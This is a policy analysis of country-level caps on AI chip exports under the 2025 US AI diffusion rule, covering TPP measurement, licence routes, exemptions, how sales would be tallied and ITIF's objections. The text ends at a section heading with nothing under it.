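# Country-level compute caps: counting sales, allocating licences and checking whether a sale crosses the limit

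## What a country compute cap is and how the 2025 US rule set one

A country compute cap, or country cap, limits the total computing power that all sellers combined may send to one country. In most export control, officials check whether the buyer in each shipment might misuse the goods or pass them on. Under a country cap, they must also check how much computing power the country has already received, so they can refuse a shipment to a buyer who poses neither risk because other buyers' earlier orders left too little room under the cap.

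The United States wrote the only detailed country cap on AI chips so far, in a January 2025 regulation known as the AI diffusion rule. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. It is still the best example of what a cap involves, because its drafters had to write specific numbers and procedures into the regulation.

### AI chips and the reasons for controlling them

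The goods at issue are AI processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the servers that contain them. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they suit AI because they perform many multiplications and additions at once. Developers train an AI model by feeding it data while an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for months. Chips are usually measured against the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia.

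This need for hardware gives governments something to control. A thief can copy a finished model's weights in an instant, but the chips for training one are physical goods that someone has to sell and ship. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), US officials listed what they feared from advanced models in the wrong hands: military and intelligence uses, help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and mass surveillance. The United States also wants to keep its edge in AI, and bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China for that reason, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

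The United States limited chip sales to countries such as India and Brazil partly because of diversion, the trade's word for goods ending up somewhere the exporter was not allowed to send them. The country began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. By the time it wrote the diffusion rule, officials were citing reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no restriction applied. A cap on sales to such a country does not stop smuggling, but it limits how many chips can be diverted. Officials also did not want clusters large enough to train the most advanced models to be built in places where they had little say over security, even if no chips were diverted.

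### Licences, exceptions and re-exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced AI chips. A licence is government permission for a particular export, and the exporter applies for one by naming the goods and the buyer. BIS publishes the review policy it will apply to each kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it will probably refuse, and a "policy of denial" is stricter still. Case-by-case review falls between the two presumptions. BIS can change which policy applies to a destination. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain semiconductors exported to China and Macau.

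A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying for a licence, though BIS may still require a certificate or a report.

A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Mexico ships American servers to Chile. US law still applies to the item after it leaves the United States, so the distributor may need a US licence even though neither party to the sale is American. BIS also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with US technology. This reach matters for a country cap, which limits the total from all sellers, because dealers in third countries could otherwise sell outside it.

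### Measuring chips by computing power

BIS counts computing power, and it does not count chips. Its unit is total processing performance (TPP), which it defines by a short formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation, the basic step of AI arithmetic, is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the 2 is there because each one counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length roughly offsets this. The speed is the theoretical peak for the whole chip, regardless of what a user achieves in practice.

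An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The strictest class of control begins at a TPP of 4,800, so the H100 is more than three times over the line. (Some smaller chips, from 1,600 TPP, fall into the same class if they pack enough performance into their area.)

The diffusion rule set the country cap at 790,000,000 TPP. In H100s, that is

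790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet that accompanied the rule, gave the same figure, "50,000 advanced GPUs per country". It also put the rule's exemption for small orders at roughly 1,700 GPUs. The legal limit for those orders was 26,900,000 TPP, which again works out at about 15,800 per chip, so the White House was evidently counting in H100s or a very similar chip.

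According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP) because individual chips differ so much in performance. The cap admits about 50,000 H100s, but it would admit only 25,000 of a newer chip with twice the TPP. A fixed cap in TPP therefore admits fewer chips with each generation, while the amount of computing stays the same.

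### The outline of the 2025 diffusion rule

BIS divided the world into three groups.

Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Taiwan, had no cap. Companies there could generally buy without a licence after certifying that they would keep to certain conditions. BIS picked governments that already had measures against diversion, and economies whose firms it expected to use AI in ways that served common interests.

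The strictest treatment applied to Macau and the countries in "Country Group D:5", which are under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS kept its existing presumption of denial for these destinations.

All other countries fell into the middle group, the only one with a country cap. For each of these countries, BIS would review licence applications under a presumption of approval until the total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, and under a policy of denial after that. BIS would keep the running total from the licences it issued. The cap was the same for every country, so India had the same allowance as Luxembourg. A country's cap could rise by up to 100 per cent if its government gave the United States suitable assurances about protecting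 the chips.

Licensed sales to the middle group counted against the cap, but buyers had other ways to obtain chips that did not. Small orders came in under a licence exception. A data-centre company could also apply to become a validated end-user, meaning one that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each order. In return, it had to meet detailed conditions on physical security, staff vetting and reporting.

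| Route into a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | In H100s, about | Uses up the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per owner of the chips, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| National validated end-user, per company, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | No |

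By 2027 a single validated company, meaning one that had passed BIS's vetting, could have held more than six times as much computing power in a country as all the licensed buyers there combined, and BIS allowed several such companies in one country. Large operators from the allied group had a separate version of this status, under which they could place up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The diffusion rule's country cap therefore limited what buyers could get through ordinary licences, without the vetting, but not the total number of chips in a country.

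BIS intended this, writing that the caps would limit diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be small enough for the exception. The cap therefore applied to a fairly narrow range of purchases, those too large for the exception and made by companies that BIS had not validated. That range includes purchases by the most worrying buyer, an unknown company that wants ten thousand chips.

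### From publication to rescission

The Biden administration published the rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau's head, Jeffery Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The stated reasons, which did not include impracticability, were that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier.

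The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in that period about which parts still applied. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in its 2026 remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The rescission removed the country tiers, the small-order exception and the validated status for data centres, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

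BIS did not replace them with a new country cap. It now requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the seller reports the sale. It reviews these applications case by case, with no numerical limit. It also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies from arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s.

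Nobody has ever run a country cap on AI chips, so there are no figures on how fast an allowance fills up or how often the count goes wrong. The evidence consists of rule texts, comments from people who expected to be subject to them, and the record of comparable systems, such as the national limits in drug-control treaties. A rule text shows what BIS meant to do and whether the parts fit together, but whether the rule would have worked with real exporters can only be inferred.

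### Three questions from ITIF

On 7 January 2025, before the rule was published, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *Export Controls on AI Chips* that country caps could not be administered. Much of its criticism was of the policy itself and would apply even to a perfectly run cap. ITIF expected that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese ones, and that governments would lobby for higher caps and resent the decisions. It would have preferred controls on the very largest clusters, which it put at 100,000 to 400,000 GPUs. Its other objections were about administration and come down to three questions.

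1. Who adds up all firms' sales? An exporter can see its own order book but not its competitors'. ITIF thought it extraordinarily difficult, perhaps "well-nigh impossible", for a company to know whether its sale would take a country over the cap, unless a US agency reviewed every sale in the industry, including those of foreign firms, and did the sum.

2. Who gets the licences when requests exceed the cap? ITIF imagined an annual cap of 25,000 GPUs and three American companies that each apply to ship 10,000. The requests come to 30,000. Officials must refuse somebody or trim everybody, and either way the government is choosing which firms make the sale.

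3. Does a signed but undelivered order use up the cap? Suppose one company reports a contract for all 25,000 GPUs. ITIF asked whether its competitors would then be shut out of the country, although the order was still unfilled.

ITIF was writing about a draft, and the published rule differed. ITIF listed twenty exempt countries, including Poland and Switzerland, but BIS put those two in the middle group. ITIF expected the rules to take effect 60 days after publication, but BIS allowed 120 days for compliance. ITIF also described the small-order exemption as subject to country caps, but the published rule limited small orders only by buyer.

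The questions still apply despite these differences, though the first is weaker. ITIF had said an exporter would not need to know the total if a government agency reviewed sales and added them up, and BIS took on much of that job. ITIF's complaint that such a process would be "burdensome" remains, as does the question of whether the agency would add up the sales correctly. The second and third questions seem, if anything, harder to answer given the published numbers. An order of 10,000 H100s, the size ITIF had in mind, comes to 158 million TPP, a fifth of the cap, so five such orders would have used up a country's allowance for all three years.

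## Defining what the cap counts and which country is charged

ITIF asked who would add up the sales, but the drafters of a cap must first define what to add up. If an Indian company orders 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Brazil, they have to decide whether to count chips or computing power, and whether to charge India or Brazil. They also have to decide which buyers to exempt. The drafters of the 2025 diffusion rule chose a workable unit but left some doubt about which country to charge. They also exempted so much that a country could have received many times its cap.

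### Chips, computing power or a ratio

A cap on the number of chips would be the easiest to understand, but buyers would use it up on the most powerful chips on sale. The computing power entering the country would then grow with each generation of chips while the official count stayed the same. Under the TPP cap, the number of chips allowed falls as chips become more powerful.

Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, calculated how far it would fall, using performance figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The table adds the TPP per chip that his numbers imply and the same calculation for the small-order exemption.

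| Nvidia part | TPP per chip, about | Chips within the country cap | Chips within one yearly small-order allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 49,901 | 1,699 |
| B200 | 35,900 | 21,987 | about 750 |
| GB300 | 59,900 | 13,192 | about 450 |

Under the cap, a country could buy either 49,901 H100s or 13,192 GB300s, about a quarter as many. Harithas expected 2027 hardware to halve the number again and concluded that a cap that looks generous soon becomes restrictive. The number of chips does fall, but by BIS's measure the two purchases provide the same computing power. The country falls behind only relative to places without a cap, where the largest clusters keep growing.

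The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave countries one fixed cap for three years, though it could have let the cap grow, as it did for validated companies. Each validated company's limit rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS based that schedule on a forecast of the clusters needed to train the largest models, with a lag of about twelve months.

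Counting in TPP takes little extra work. Under the diffusion rule, an applicant added up the TPP of every chip in the order and wrote the total on the licence application. An order for 2,000 H100s (31.6 million TPP) and 1,000 GB300s (59.9 million) comes to 91.5 million TPP. Each chip model has a fixed rating, so two exporters selling the same chip should report the same figure for it.

The cutoff for which chips count causes more trouble, because BIS counted only chips in the strictest controlled class. A chip below 4,800 TPP was in that class only if its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. A chip with 4,700 TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres, about the size of an H100, has a density just under that line, so it would not have counted. A country could have imported 100,000 of them, or 470 million TPP, on top of its full cap. Any cap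 that excludes chips below some threshold has a gap like this, but without a threshold, officials would have to count the graphics cards in ordinary gaming computers.

BIS has also used ratios, which adjust automatically as the market grows. In January 2026 it began case-by-case review of exports of some chips to China and Macau, under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). One condition limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If US customers receive 100,000 units of a chip for domestic use, up to 50,000 may go to China and Macau combined.

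The 2025 rule set separate limits for large operators from the allied group, as shares of their worldwide AI computing power. Such an operator could place at most 7 per cent in any one middle-group country and at most 25 per cent outside the allied group, and an American operator had to keep at least half in the United States. An operator with the equivalent of two million H100s worldwide could thus have put 140,000 in one middle-group country, nearly three times what the cap allowed all ordinary licence holders there combined.

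Ratios like these are fairly easy to check because one company holds both numbers. A chipmaker has records of what it shipped to each market, and a cloud operator knows what it owns. A ratio for a whole country would be harder to check. If Brazil could receive, say, 2 per cent of the world's AI chips, someone would have to count the world's sales as well as Brazil's, and Brazil's limit would change each time a company in Japan bought AI chips.

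### Host country or home country

The capped licensing policy in the 2025 rule applied to exports to any middle-group country, and to exports to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in one. But the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would calculate the total by adding up the TPP "licensed to each destination". The Indian company's 10,000 H100s would therefore add 158 million TPP to Brazil's total, not India's.

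The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same answer in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a web page of questions and answers about the rule. It said that a licence for a company without validated status counted against the host country's allocation. This settles which country is charged when a firm from one capped country builds in another. The answer is less clear if one of the two countries is Germany, which had no cap.

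| Buyer based in | Data centre in | How BIS reviews the application | Total that rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Brazil | Presumption of approval until the cap is full | Brazil's |
| India | Germany | Two provisions apply | None, as Germany has no cap |
| Germany | Brazil | Two provisions apply | Brazil's |

The trouble comes from two overlapping provisions. Under the first, BIS presumes approval, with no limit, for exports to an allied country or to a company based in one. Under the second, it presumes approval only up to the cap for exports to a middle-group country or to a company based in one. Both provisions cover exports to an Indian company building in Germany or a German company building in Brazil.

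The capped provision was described in its heading as BIS's policy for "all other destinations", which suggests that it was meant to cover only what the uncapped provision did not. On that reading, a German company without validated status could get a licence for Brazil even after Brazil's cap was full. Its chips would still count towards Brazil's total because they were licensed to Brazil. A buyer not bound by the cap could therefore use up the allowance, and the next Brazilian applicant would face a policy of denial. BIS never enforced the rule, so it never had to choose between the readings.

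Charging the host country makes each country's total easy to calculate. Every application names a destination, and BIS required a separate application for each capped country, so Brazil's total is the sum of the approved applications for Brazil. But charging the host country also lets one company use several countries' allowances. An Indian company that wanted 200,000 H100s without going through validation could apply for 50,000 in each of four countries.

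Charging the home country would stop that, but whoever kept the total would have to trace who owns each buyer. US law already requires this for countries under an arms embargo. Guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company itself is (Rosenbaum and Levitt, Holland & Knight, 2026).

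An embargo, however, requires knowing only whether a company's home country is embargoed. If a chain of holding companies might end in either China or Russia, the answer is the same. A cap by home country requires identifying the exact country, and checking it again whenever ownership changes. If a Singaporean group bought the Indian company, 158 million TPP would have to move from India's account to Singapore's, even though no chip had moved.

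A drafter could also charge the country whose companies use the computing power, since a data centre may rent out its chips to customers anywhere. BIS took a step in this direction with its 2026 remote-access rule, which sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for customers from embargoed countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the access that such customers receive at one data centre, or at several linked ones that share work. An operator can calculate that total from its own contracts, but a national total would require collecting contracts from data centres worldwide and revising the figures whenever a customer came or went.

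### What BIS left out of the count

BIS started every country's count at zero and excluded chips exported before 2025. Malaysia, which Harithas describes as on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, therefore had the same allowance as a country with no AI chips. This meant BIS did not have to count the chips already abroad, but its official total would be a poor measure of how much computing power a country had.

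BIS intended to start a new count with exports from January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with the new licence requirement until 15 May. Judging by Morrison Foerster's account of what BIS restored and what it added in November 2026, the licence requirement before the diffusion rule covered only certain groups of countries, and Malaysia was not in them. An exporter could therefore have shipped chips to Malaysia in February 2025 without applying for a licence. BIS planned to track the total through the purchase orders attached to licence applications, so it would have missed those sales.

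#### Small orders

BIS called the small-order exception License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP). If thirty buyers in one country each took the full yearly allowance, none of it counting against the cap, they would receive

30 × 26,900,000 = 807,000,000 TPP

in a single year, which is more than the cap allowed in three. Over the three years, they would receive 2,421 million, about three times the cap. Each buyer would certify that it was within its own limit, but nobody had a limit on the number of buyers.

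For this purpose the buyer was the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security let owners from the allied group count a shipment against the allowance of a different company that would operate the chips. A Japanese leasing firm could in principle have owned all 807 million TPP, provided that thirty separate operators in the destination country ran the chips.

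How much the small-order exception matters depends on what the cap is for. BIS called the quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", and thirty scattered purchases of 1,700 chips each do not make a large cluster. The exception looks weaker as protection against diversion, since a smuggler can use small lots as well as large ones. Officials have since set a tighter threshold in a riskier setting. WilmerHale points out that a data centre may now offer customers from embargoed countries 12 million TPP without a licence, which is less than half of the old small-order allowance.

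#### Validated companies

National validated end-users had by far the largest exemption. BIS's schedule allowed one company to hold 949.5 million TPP in a country by the second quarter of 2025, more than the whole country cap. By 2027, three such companies could together have held 15,192 million TPP, or 19 times the cap, and none of it would have counted toward the country's total.

Leaving these companies out makes the country total easier to keep, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not have to record each of their purchases. Keeping the total becomes harder when a company changes status. Suppose a company buys 300 million TPP under ordinary licences, and BIS then validates it. According to BIS's question page, the company no longer needs licences and gets its own allocation, which does not count against the country's. BIS did not explain what would happen to the 300 million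 TPP already counted towards the country's total.

If the 300 million TPP stays on the country's account, the country has 490 million left for everyone else. The company's own limit covers everything it has installed, so the same chips also count against that limit, and the two accounts together record 600 million TPP for 300 million TPP of chips. If the 300 million moves to the company's account, other buyers in the country can import another 300 million TPP under its cap, even though the company's chips are still there.

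The wording of the regulation favours continuing to count a company's chips against the country's cap after the company is validated. BIS was to total whatever it had licensed to a country since 2025, and its list of reasons for removing chips from the count (loss, damage, failure, relocation and resale) did not include a change in the owner's status. The purpose of the rule favours removing the chips, because BIS wanted companies to seek validation, and a government would have had a reason to help if each success freed room under its cap.

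The reverse case, in which BIS revokes a company's validated status, is worse. The company might by then hold several billion TPP. Counting those chips against the country's cap would put the country far over it at once, but leaving them out would let a company BIS no longer trusts hold chips that count against no limit.

#### Goods in factories and warehouses

Chips often enter a country only so that a factory can build them into servers for customers elsewhere. If these chips counted against the cap, a country with a large server industry could use up its cap on machines that soon left. BIS therefore created an exception for private companies that develop, make or store the equipment, and stated that these shipments would not count. The exception did not cover anyone who used the chips to train an AI model.

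In return, companies had to account for the controlled items going into and out of each facility, and update the records at least every six months. That is a long interval, because a truck can remove the goods in an afternoon. The records give a "number of controlled items", while the country total is in TPP, so an auditor would need to know the model of every chip to compare them. The exception required companies to keep the records but set no dates for sending them to BIS. Moving a chip from the warehouse to a local data centre needed a separate authorisation, and if that was an ordinary licence, the chip was added to the country's total at that point.

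#### Chips that nobody licenses

A total built from US licences includes only chips whose sellers apply for one. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *bis to rescind rule on export controls for ai chips*, BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Chinese advanced chips, including some Huawei Ascend chips, risked violating US export controls. The warning may deter buyers, but a Chinese company that sells Ascend chips abroad is unlikely to apply for a US licence.

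ITIF had predicted that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. In early 2025 Harithas thought Huawei could not fill the gap soon, because it was one to two generations behind in performance and manufacturing. Licence totals leave out Chinese chips, so they understate a country's computing power more as the Chinese share of its chips grows. The country's actual capacity can then exceed the cap while its licence total stays below it.

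### Doubling a cap by government agreement

The limit could also rise by up to 100 per cent if a government gave suitable assurances. BIS created a list in the regulations for such countries, but the list was empty when published. An exporter could start the process by stating in a licence application that it wanted a higher limit for a country and naming the foreign officials whom US agencies should contact.

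This changes the limit but not the total counted against it. Because the increase could be anything up to 100 per cent, exporters would have had to look up each country's limit as well as its total. BIS also gave no procedure for cases where a government later withdrew its assurances. A country with 1,200 million TPP of approved licences would then be 410 million over the ordinary cap. BIS could refuse new applications, but the cap provision gave it no way to reduce the total.

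### The March 2026 draft

After the Trump administration announced that it would drop the diffusion rule, its officials worked on a replacement with a different way of counting. According to a Reuters report on the draft, carried by The Indian Express as *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government. For 200,000 or more, officials were considering requiring foreign countries to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. Even installations of under 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored them and the buyer accepted software that stopped the chips from being linked into a cluster.

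Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the draft's top tier applied to any entity running 200,000 or more GB300s in one country, and that the licensing would also cover the eighteen allies. The draft thus went back to counting chips, with the GB300 as the unit. There would have been roughly one agreement per big buyer, and nobody would have had to total the chips in a country. Five companies could each have run 190,000 GB300s in Brazil without any of them reaching the top tier.

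The quantities were also much larger than in 2025. At about 59,900 TPP each, 200,000 GB300s total roughly 12,000 million TPP, or 15 times the old country cap. Even the 1,000-chip tier, at about 60 million TPP, was more than twice the old small-order allowance.

A limit per owner is much easier to check than a country cap. The seller cannot see what its customer has bought from competitors, but the customer knows its own total and can be asked to certify it or open its site to inspectors. Under a country cap, the customer knows no more than the seller does about other buyers' purchases.

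The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March 2026 without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported from the government's website in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. An administration official told reporters that the discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Tom's Hardware suspected disagreement inside the government in *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, but offered no evidence for it. The department had already rejected any return to the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

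The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted neither the tiers nor a country total in its November 2026 rule, but it did require some of the data needed to calculate a total. In the five countries newly subject to a licence requirement under the rule, exporters who use the exemption for American-owned buyers must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information, according to WilmerHale. BIS could add the quantities in these reports to those in approved licences to get a figure for each of the five countries, but it has set no limit to compare the figure with.

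## Keeping a running total of every firm's sales

Once the drafters have chosen a unit and decided which country's cap each sale counts against, someone has to add up the sales. ITIF was right to doubt that exporters could do this. BIS proposed to keep the total itself by requiring almost every seller to ask it for permission. Exporters would not have to add up the sales, but they still could not tell in advance whether a particular application would succeed.

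### Why no seller can work out the total

A server maker in Taiwan might receive an order for 500 servers from a data centre in Malaysia. Each server holds eight H100s, so the order comes to 4,000 chips, or 63.2 million TPP. To find out whether the order fits under a cap of 790 million TPP, the server maker needs to know what every other firm has sold into Malaysia since the count began. Its competitors keep their order books secret, and competition law discourages firms from comparing sales figures.

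Even Nvidia could not reliably tell from its own sales whether a country had reached its cap. ITIF put Nvidia's share of the world market for AI chips at 70 to 95 per cent. If Nvidia had sold exactly 700 million TPP into Malaysia, and its share there matched its share worldwide, the total from all firms would be between 737 million and 1,000 million TPP, a range that includes the cap.

Nvidia often does not know its own sales total for a country either. In the usual chain, as Libnanews' *Como as restrições dos EUA mudam para os clientes* describes it, a chip maker supplies the processor, an integrator builds it into a server, a distributor takes the order, and a data centre installs the machine. Nvidia may record a sale to an integrator in Taiwan, and the integrator a sale to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor may be the first company in the chain to know that the servers are going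 to Malaysia. Adding up every company's sales would not give the right total, because the same 4,000 chips would be counted three times, as 12,000.

The host government may know no more than the sellers. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, by contrast, said in November that his government tracks how data centres there deploy such chips.

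### What public data can and cannot tell an outsider

A company exporting goods from the United States normally files an electronic record in the government's Automated Export System. These filings are a poor basis for a running total of AI chip sales, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips and much of the server assembly also happens outside the United States. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia generates no American export filing. The US government also keeps individual filings confidential, so competitors can see only published statistics for broad classes of goods.

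Company accounts have a different weakness, because they may record where a customer is billed instead of where the chips end up. Nvidia reported that Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of its revenue from chip sales, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Wong said the gap exists because most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country.

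The difference can change whether a country appears to exceed its cap. If the world bought a million H100s in a year, an outsider using revenue figures would count about 220,000 of them towards Singapore's total, more than four times the 2025 cap. Counting only the chips used in Singapore would give 10,000, a fifth of the cap. The other 210,000 are in data centres elsewhere, but the accounts don't show where, so the totals for other countries are too low by amounts outsiders can't work out.

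Import statistics cover goods that entered the country, but they give the value of those goods, not the number of chips. Indonesia imported $3.3 billion worth of semiconductors in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026). That figure includes every kind of chip, including those for cars and telephones. To convert it to TPP, an outsider has to guess what share was spent on AI chips and what each one cost. At an assumed $30,000 per H100, a share of one tenth gives 11,000 chips, or 22 per cent of the cap, while a share of one half gives 55,000, which is over the cap. Customs offices also tend to class a finished server as a computer, so the semiconductor figure may miss the most important imports.

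Independent analysts can correct for some of this by following data-centre construction and server shipments. Their estimates are useful for judging a policy but too coarse to show whether a single order would cross the limit. If an analyst estimates a country's total at 700 million TPP, give or take 20 per cent, the margin of error is 140 million TPP either way, well above the 79 million TPP in an order of 5,000 H100s.

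### How BIS planned to keep the count

BIS planned to count the permissions it issues rather than estimate sales, so it first had to make sure that sellers everywhere needed one.

The diffusion rule therefore required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any destination in the world, with exceptions for allies, small orders and some other cases. One reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave was "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. A licence requirement for American exporters alone would have missed the server maker in Taiwan. BIS reached that company through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if the maker relied on particular kinds of US technology or software, or if the factory or its main equipment is a product of such technology. Until 2025 it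 applied to advanced chips bound for certain groups of countries, but BIS then replaced the list of groups with "worldwide".

The Taiwanese company would have had to apply to BIS for its Malaysian order, although no American firm was a party to it and the servers never entered the United States. This requirement was BIS's answer to the part of ITIF's objection about foreign firms. It covered the many foreign assemblers and distributors that handle Nvidia's products, but not sellers of chips made without American technology.

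Sellers would then file one application per country in SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, stating the TPP. BIS also asked for the purchase order and encouraged applicants to show their calculations in a cover letter. If the form for the Taiwanese order listed 6.32 million TPP instead of 63.2 million, the purchase order would reveal the error.

BIS would add up the approved applications. It wrote that it would total the TPP "licensed to each destination in a given calendar year", but the cap covered three years together. Suppose BIS licenses 300 million TPP to a country in 2025 and 400 million in 2026, then receives an application for 200 million in 2027. Counted over three years, the application would bring the country's total to 900 million, above the cap of 790 million. Counted by calendar year, the total would be 200 million, and a country could receive 2,370 million by the end of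 2027 without exceeding the cap.

The three-year reading is almost certainly right, because elsewhere in the rule BIS called the 790 million a cumulative figure for the whole period to the end of 2027. The phrase about calendar years looks like a drafting slip. BIS also gave two different starting dates for the count. In the rule it used the effective date, 13 January 2025, but on its website it gave 1 January. The twelve days hardly matter in practice, and BIS had said that the Federal Register text would prevail in any conflict. Still, slips like these make it easy for two people to compute different totals from the same licences.

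As the last step, BIS put a "Country Allocation Dashboard" on its website, with a table of each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to date. It promised the public "timely updates" but set no schedule. The page is dated 15 January 2025, the day BIS published the rule.

### An exporter checks the dashboard

Suppose the system has been running for two years, and an American company has found a buyer in Chile for 6,000 H100s, or 94.8 million TPP. The company checks the dashboard and sees that BIS has licensed sales of 640 million TPP to Chile, which leaves room for 150 million. It signs a contract, attaches the purchase order and applies for a licence.

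The licensing officer has more information than the dashboard gives the company:

| Chile's account | Million TPP | Could the exporter see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed at the last posting | 640 | Yes |
| Licensed since the last posting | 60 | No |
| A rival's application, filed earlier and still under review | 80 | No |
| The exporter's own order | 94.8 | It knows this figure |

Even before counting the rival's application, Chile has 90 million TPP left, so the exporter's order is 4.8 million TPP too large, or about 300 chips. Had the exporter known, it could have sold the buyer 5,690 H100s within the cap. If BIS approves the rival's application first, Chile has 10 million TPP left, enough for about 630 chips. The dashboard was accurate on the day BIS posted it, and the exporter read it correctly.

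BIS could narrow the gap by updating the table whenever it issued a licence and adding a column for pending applications. The exporter would then see 80 million TPP pending ahead of it. It would not know whether BIS would approve that application, but it could offer the buyer a smaller order or a delivery spread over two periods.

Even a perfect dashboard cannot reserve part of a country's allowance for a company. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Harithas and Fang-Wei Lin, a former lawyer at the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, notes that an allowance available when negotiations begin may be gone when they end. Lin and Harithas expected companies to respond by applying too early, based on agreements that were not yet final, and the quantities might then change after BIS had recorded them.

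The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry's revenue, made the same prediction in its comments to BIS. It added that some applicants would ask for more than they needed, partly to shut competitors out. BIS required a firm purchase order to discourage this. Wherever companies got round that requirement, the dashboard would have overstated what a country was going to receive, and honest applicants would have stayed away from a country that still had room under its cap.

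#### How much of ITIF's question this answers

An exporter does not need to know the total to comply with the law. It may ship if it holds a licence, but if it needs one and has none, it may not ship, even to a country with no sales counted against its cap. Its duty is to apply for any licence it needs and describe the order truthfully.

Exporters still face a commercial risk. ITIF called the existing licence process for AI chips "unpredictable, expensive, and time consuming", and a country cap adds unpredictability that the exporter cannot reduce. In ordinary licensing, a company can improve its chances by choosing respectable customers and documenting them well. But if orders placed with other firms have filled the cap, its application faces a policy of denial, and it may already have spent months on the deal.

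This objection is weaker than the one ITIF started with. Businesses bid for contracts they may lose, and they can write a contract that lapses if BIS refuses the licence, as the diffusion rule expressly allowed. But sellers still bear a cost, and it falls most heavily on small ones with few deals to spread it over.

### What a published total gives away

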